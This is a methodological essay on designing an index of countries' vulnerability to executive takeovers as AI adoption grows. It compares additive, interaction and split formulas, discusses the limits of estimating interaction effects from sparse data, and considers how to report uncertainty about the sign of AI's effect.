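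Each of the three designs below gives a state a score V for its vulnerability to an executive takeover, where a higher score means a takeover is more likely to succeed. A is AI adoption and I is institutional strength, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights and countries are illustrative. Country P has high AI adoption (A = 0.8) and strong institutions (I = 0.9). Country Q has the same adoption but weak institutions (I = 0.2). Country R has low adoption (A = 0.2) and middling institutions (I = 0.5).

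### The additive design

V = 0.5(1 − I) + 0.5A

This score gives half its weight to institutional weakness and half to adoption. P scores 0.45, Q 0.80 and R 0.35. The marginal effect of adoption, meaning the change in the score per unit of adoption with everything else held fixed, is 0.5 in every country. Like CORDA's simple average, the formula can't give AI a larger effect where courts are weak.

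The additive design needs only one adoption figure and one rating of institutions for each country, but the designer has to assume that AI adds the same amount of risk in P as in Q, and that it always adds risk.

### The interaction design

V = 0.7 − 0.5I + 0.24A − 0.4AI

Here 0.7 is the score of a country with no AI and no working institutions. Perfect institutions would lower that by 0.5, and full adoption without any institutions would raise it by 0.24. The last term multiplies adoption by institutional strength, so it lowers the score most where both are high. The marginal effect of adoption is now

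0.24 − 0.4I

which is positive when I is below 0.6, zero at 0.6 and negative above it.

| Country | Additive score | Interaction score | Interaction score if the country had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (A = 0.8, I = 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Q (A = 0.8, I = 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| R (A = 0.2, I = 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

P's vulnerability score is higher than R's under the additive design, but R's is about three times P's under the interaction design. Adoption has lowered P's score by 0.10 and raised Q's by 0.13.

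The same term also implies that courts and auditors matter more in a state that has adopted more AI. Each unit of I now lowers the score by 0.5 + 0.4A, which is 0.5 in a country without AI and 0.82 in P or Q. That implication is plausible, since a court may be the last check on an order that no clerk has to carry out, but a designer who rejects it can't keep the sign change.

The threshold of 0.6 is the ratio of two invented weights. If the weight on adoption were 0.16 instead of 0.24, the sign would change at I = 0.4 and R would gain from adopting more AI. If it were 0.32, the sign would change at 0.8. The reasons for expecting a threshold came from considering courts, auditors and local radio stations, and they don't determine its value.

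In the interaction design, the effect of AI shrinks gradually to zero and then reverses as institutions improve, so a small error in rating a country's courts changes its score only slightly. An additive formula with a switch, which counts adoption against a country when I is below 0.6 and in its favour above that, would avoid the extra term but make the score jump at the threshold. If a country with A = 0.8 improved its institutions from 0.59 to 0.61, its score would fall from 0.61 to 0.30.

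The design also assumes that institutions stay constant as adoption rises, contrary to the erosion claim. If P raises its adoption from 0.8 to 0.9, the direct effect lowers its score by about 0.012. If the change also weakens P's institutions by as little as 0.015, from 0.9 to 0.885, that gain disappears. Political events can change a country's score even faster. If I were measured only by V-Dem's score for legislative constraints, the fall of that score to 0.61 in the United States in 2025 would have removed almost all the benefit of adoption in this formula, with no change in the government's software.

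### The split design

V = 0.4(1 − I) + 0.4C + 0.2(1 − D)

This formula divides total adoption into C, the part that runs through control points, and D, the part that independent overseers hold. Suppose most of P's AI runs through a single system that the president's office administers, so that C is 0.7 and D is 0.1. P then scores 0.50, but it would score 0.14 if the two figures were reversed. Total adoption is 0.8 and the courts are the same in both cases.

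A new round of adoption can raise or lower the vulnerability score, depending on who gets the systems. If a share *s* of the new AI goes to control points and the rest goes to overseers, the effect per unit is 0.4*s* − 0.2(1 − *s*), which is zero when *s* is one third. With these weights, the score falls only if overseers receive more than twice as much of the new AI as control points do.

The interaction and split designs can give different results for the same country. In the next table, country P has strong courts but most of its AI is in the president's office, while country Q has weak courts but most of its AI is with auditors, opposition parties and newspapers.

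| Country | Interaction design, no AI → with AI | Split design, no AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| P (C = 0.7, D = 0.1) | 0.25 → 0.15 | 0.24 → 0.50 |
| Q (C = 0.1, D = 0.7) | 0.60 → 0.73 | 0.52 → 0.42 |

This is the earlier dispute over whether institutions or the holders of the AI systems determine the sign of AI's effect. None of the data described so far can settle it, so a designer who publishes only one of these formulas takes a side in it.

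As written, the split design understates Q's vulnerability because it gives Q's auditors the same credit as P's, although Brazil's audits changed elections only where a local radio station could report them. Replacing D with D × I fixes this, because overseers' AI then counts only to the extent that institutions can use its findings. P with C = 0.1 and D = 0.7 would score 0.15, almost the same as before. Q would score 0.53, slightly worse than with no AI.

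Of the three designs, this one needs the data that are hardest to get. Where procurement records are missing, country experts could answer narrow questions, such as whether one account can stop payments in several ministries, or whether the audit office keeps its own copy of the logs. The designer would also have to check that the overseers are independent. If a president buys excellent software for an audit office and then appoints a relative to run the office, then regardless of the contract's terms, he has raised C.

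### Why multiplying the scores is not enough

Analysts who want components to depend on one another often multiply them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula common in national security:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Applied to the two ingredients here, it suggests V = A × (1 − I). P scores 0.08, Q 0.64 and R 0.10, which is the same ranking as in the interaction design. But the marginal effect of adoption is 1 − I, which is 0.1 in P and 0.8 in Q. This effect can fall to zero in a country with perfect institutions, but it can never become negative, so P could still lower its vulnerability score by taking software away from its auditors. The formula also gives a score of zero to any country without AI, however weak its courts, although people seized power long before computers existed.

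A geometric mean has the same limit. For the same two ingredients it gives 0.28 for P, 0.80 for Q and 0.32 for R, and more AI still raises every score. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses a geometric mean to combine two categories of vulnerability in INFORM, an index of the risk of humanitarian crises. That is reasonable for INFORM, since neither social deprivation nor a large number of vulnerable people is likely to make a disaster easier to bear. Switching to a geometric mean moved New Zealand nine places in the CORDA pilot index, but it could not have made AI lower vulnerability instead of raising it.

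Mathematicians build this limit into the definition of an averaging formula. *Bounded Generalized Mixture Functions* (2018) defines an aggregation function as one that takes several numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one number in the same range. The function must return 0 when every input is 0 and 1 when every input is 1, and its result must never fall when an input rises. The simple average, the minimum and the maximum all qualify. If a designer enters AI as a risk, an index built on any such function can't score a state as less vulnerable because it uses more AI.

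Even the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the weighted sum that can model interaction between criteria, obeys a version of the rule. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) explains that it gives a weight to every group of criteria, and that adding a criterion to a group can't reduce the group's weight. With two inputs, adoption might have a weight of 0.4 in countries where it is lower than institutional weakness and 0.2 where it is higher. The smaller weight could be zero but not negative. The interaction design can change the sign of AI's effect only because it isn't an aggregation function in this sense.

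When an index multiplies its factors and AI affects more than one of them, AI's net effect can change sign depending on the size of each effect. Suppose software for watching army officers cuts the chance of a coup attempt in a decade from 10% to 9% but raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 50% to 60%, because ordinary citizens become afraid to defend the government. The chance of a successful coup then rises from 5% to 5.4%. If the software had cut the chance of an attempt to 8%, the chance of a successful coup would have fallen to 4.8%. The Federation's report warns that AI may affect all three factors at once and that the factors are not independent. It calls the formula a heuristic, "not a literal equation". A designer using the formula should therefore work out AI's effect on each factor separately rather than score AI only under vulnerability.

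### Estimating where the sign changes

Ideally, a designer would estimate the weights from data. The usual method is a regression with an interaction term:

V = β₀ + β₁A + β₂I + β₃AI + other factors

The effect of adoption in this model is β₁ + β₃I, as Liu, Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*. The effect changes sign where I equals −β₁/β₃, if this value lies between 0 and 1.

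Far too few seizures have occurred to estimate how AI's effect varies with the strength of institutions. If adoption raised the success rate of attempted takeovers from 50% to 60%, a researcher would need about 385 attempts in high-adoption countries and as many in low-adoption ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To show that AI's effect differs by 10 percentage points between strong and weak institutions, she would need about four times as many in total, or some 3,100 attempts. Goldsmith lists 147 sudden takeovers, about two a year since 1950. At that rate, fewer than ten have occurred since chatbots reached the public, and few of those in countries with strong institutions. Gandhi and colleagues describe a similar problem in measuring resilience generally, where sparse data on past shocks make it hard to weight variables and to work out how they depend on one another.

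Researchers can get more cases by studying something more common than seizures of power, such as falls in the quality of elections. But the threshold they find will apply to election quality, and the threshold for seizures may be different.

Another difficulty is that few countries combine heavy adoption with weak institutions. A regression will still produce an estimate for such countries by extending a straight line from the others in the data. Liu and colleagues show how misleading this can be, using a study of whether UN Security Council approval increases Americans' support for their government's foreign policy. The study found that the effect depended on how far the Council's preferences were from those of the United States. When Liu and colleagues replotted the data, they found that almost the whole slope came from six cases of Council approval, all within a narrow range of preferences.

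A large dataset doesn't remove this problem. Liu and colleagues also re-examined a study of nearly two million speeches in the US Congress, which compared how often legislators from the president's party and the opposing party mentioned the president. Districts that overwhelmingly support a president elect few legislators from the other party, so there was little to compare at the extremes. The estimates became more stable once Liu and colleagues dropped the cases with no good comparison. The designer of a vulnerability index could likewise give no estimate for countries like Q until enough of them exist. A wrong sign could do the most harm in those countries, so the designer would have to explain clearly why the estimate is missing.

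The straight line is an assumption. Yiqing Xu, one of the guide's authors, had earlier worked with Jens Hainmueller and Jonathan Mummolo to replicate 46 interaction effects from leading political science journals, and they found that the effect changed at a steady rate in only about 48% of them. PRIO argues that purchased surveillance helps governments most where institutions partly work, which is a reason to expect a curve here. If PRIO is right, the true effect of adoption might be +0.05 where I is 0.1, +0.20 where it is 0.4 and −0.10 where it is 0.9. The best-fitting straight line through those points gives about +0.13, +0.07 and −0.05. An index based on that line would make AI look most dangerous in dictatorships and would understate its danger in weak democracies by about two thirds.

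Liu and colleagues recommend sorting cases into three or four groups by the strength of the conditioning variable and estimating the effect in each. With this check, a study of how presidential elections affect the number of parties in legislative elections found an effect that was small, then clearly negative, then close to zero as the number of presidential candidates rose. The original straight-line estimate had risen steadily. A vulnerability study of a few dozen countries would have only about ten in each group, so the check might miss such a curve.

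Wealth can also produce a false change of sign. Suppose AI has no effect, wealth makes takeovers harder only where courts are strong, and rich countries adopt more AI. A regression that multiplies institutions by adoption, but not by wealth, will then make AI appear to protect countries with strong courts. Blackwell and Olson describe this bias in *Reducing Model Misspecification and Bias in the Estimation of Interactions*. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Interacted Models*, Feigenberg, Ost and Qureshi replicated 205 estimates from 17 papers in the *American Economic Review* and found that leaving out such terms mattered in about 60% of the papers. Multiplying institutions by every other variable as well can reduce the bias, but Blackwell and Olson warn that it can also make the estimates unstable, and a study of about 100 countries would be especially prone to this problem.

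Even a sound estimate would leave a wide band of countries in which nobody could be confident of the sign. The variance of the estimated effect at a given level of institutional strength is

Var(β₁) + I² × Var(β₃) + 2I × Cov(β₁, β₃)

Suppose a study estimated β₁ as 0.24 and β₃ as −0.4, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.12 and a correlation of −0.9 between the two estimates. Each coefficient would be clearly different from zero. But the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect would exclude zero only where I was below about 0.4 or above about 0.8, so the study could not determine the sign of the effect for R. If the researcher wanted to be 95% confident about every level of I at once, they would need wider intervals, which Liu and colleagues call uniform confidence intervals.

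### Asking experts instead

When the data are this thin, index designers usually turn to experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. One question was how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now, and the median expert expected little change. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

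Those answers are about the speed of AI progress, and they don't isolate the effect of a country's own adoption or show how it varies with institutions. But some of the more pessimistic forecasters argued that rapid progress widens the range of political outcomes while making undemocratic ones more likely. The interaction design also widens the range of scores. Without AI, scores run from 0.2 in a country with perfect institutions to 0.7 in one with none. With full adoption, they run from 0.04 to 0.94.

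An index designer could ask experts directly about the sign of the effect. The experts would read descriptions of countries like P, Q and R, estimate the chance that a takeover would succeed in each, and then repeat the estimates after a change in who uses AI. Varying one feature at a time would show whether they think the courts or the holders of the AI systems matter more. Their answers would still be opinions about events that hardly any of them have seen, and they may agree only because they have read the same few papers.

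### One score or several

The formulas so far are for executive takeovers. Surveillance can have the opposite effect on other kinds of seizure, and averaging them into a single score may hide both effects. Suppose software for monitoring army officers lowers a country's vulnerability to a coup against the government from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises its vulnerability to an executive takeover from 0.4 to 0.6. The average stays at 0.45. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the software made no difference, even though it moved a good deal of power from the generals to the president.

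Separate scores would also let each formula have its own threshold. AI that watches soldiers might lower vulnerability to a coup at every level of institutional strength, while its effect on vulnerability to a takeover might change sign at a strength of 0.6. For a seizure by a company's leaders, the main variable might be the number of independent suppliers the government has, which none of the three formulas includes.

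However, each extra score divides data that are already too thin, and there are no cases of private seizure at all. The kinds of seizure also overlap. Governments could advertise whichever score makes them look best. For example, a dictator whose spies have made a coup almost impossible could advertise an excellent coup score.

Those objections are a good reason not to invent precise numbers for every kind of seizure, but they don't justify averaging opposite effects. An index could publish separate scores for coups and executive takeovers. For private seizures, it could list the relevant facts, such as how many suppliers each ministry depends on, without a score. A designer who must have a single number could weight each vulnerability by the chance of that kind of attempt, but the result would need a different name because it would estimate how often seizures happen.

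### Reporting that the sign is unknown

A single score for P conceals how much it depends on the formula, because the three designs put P anywhere from 0.14 to 0.50. An index could publish a range instead. Suppose the designer is sure only that the effect of full adoption lies between −0.1 and +0.3, and that it may differ from country to country. Starting from the interaction design's scores without AI, the ranges are:

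| Country | Score without AI | Range with its current AI |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.51 |

Q is the most vulnerable of the three whatever the effect of AI. The ranges for P and R overlap, so either could be the safer of the two. P's range is four times as wide as R's because P has adopted four times as much AI, which suggests that investigators would learn more by finding out who controls the systems in P than in R.

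A range doesn't show whether the evidence is conflicting or scarce. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates a way to separate the two with a six-sided die that has only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Belief, the evidence for rolling a star, is 1/6. Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, is 4/6 because all three hidden sides could have stars. Someone asked for a probability might reasonably say 1/3, without indicating that half the die was hidden.

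Lohn records an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that something will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An index designer could use the same format for the sign of AI's effect. For P, [0.3, 0.2, 0.5] would mean some evidence that adoption lowers vulnerability, a little less that it raises it, and a great deal of ignorance. The judgement [0.6, 0.4, 0] has the same balance of evidence but no ignorance. Someone asked for a single probability that adoption lowers vulnerability would probably say 60% in both cases, although new research would be much more useful in the first. An analyst can also discount an adviser who seems overconfident. In Lohn's example, an expert's claim of [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] if the expert is only 30% reliable.

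The numbers are still subjective, and Lohn cautions that when experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility may not work as lower and upper limits on a probability. Few newspaper readers would understand the triplets, so a published table could label AI's effect in each country "raises", "lowers" or "unclear" and put the triplets in a technical annex.

The main objection to reporting uncertainty is that people ignore it. Journalists will rank countries by the middle of each range, much as IndiaAI ranked countries by the IMF's preparedness scores against the IMF's advice. A government could also quote only the favourable end of its range. Labels for the sign of the effect, such as "raises" or "unclear", are harder to misuse in this way because they can't be averaged.

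Outside auditors could test the labels. The Joint Research Centre's *JRC statistical audit of the INFORM Risk index* (2024) examined an index of 74 indicators in 191 countries and the effect of its main modelling assumptions. It found that the index adequately represented most of the underlying data. An audit of a vulnerability index would need to vary the sign assigned to AI's effect as well as the weights, and report which countries' positions changed.

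### The case for the simple score

Some designers will still prefer the additive score, for good reasons. It is easy to check by hand, and a minister who disputes it can see which of its two numbers to challenge. The interaction design adds a weight that nobody can estimate well, and with little data, including a badly estimated term can do more harm than omitting it. The additive score's errors also seem safer. A country that heeds a false warning about AI loses some efficiency, whereas a country that wrongly believes AI is protecting it might lose its democracy.

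The argument from caution fails when the AI in question belongs to the overseers. Suppose P's AI is mostly with its auditors and courts (C = 0.1, D = 0.7), and the government takes most of it back, leaving D at 0.2. The additive score falls from 0.45 to 0.20, while the score in the split design rises from 0.14 to 0.24. A president who wanted to take AI away from the audit office could cite the additive index in support. The additive score can also lead a donor to the wrong country. A donor who used it to choose two of the three countries for court funding would pick Q and P and leave out R, whose courts are much weaker than P's.

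A designer who worries most about control points can raise the weight on C in the split design without penalising auditors for buying software. The formula would still fit on one line of a spreadsheet. Its assumptions are also clearer than those of the additive formula, which is easy to read but doesn't show whether its designer considered that AI could help.

The additive score does little harm when comparing countries that all have weak institutions. Below the threshold, adoption raises vulnerability under both designs, and they will usually rank such countries in much the same order. But the additive score is a poor choice for a worldwide index that includes both Denmark and Uganda.

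Many designers will have only readiness scores, and none of the three formulas can make up for what those scores leave out. These designers would do better to leave AI out of the total and publish whatever is known about each country's control points and overseers next to its score for institutions.
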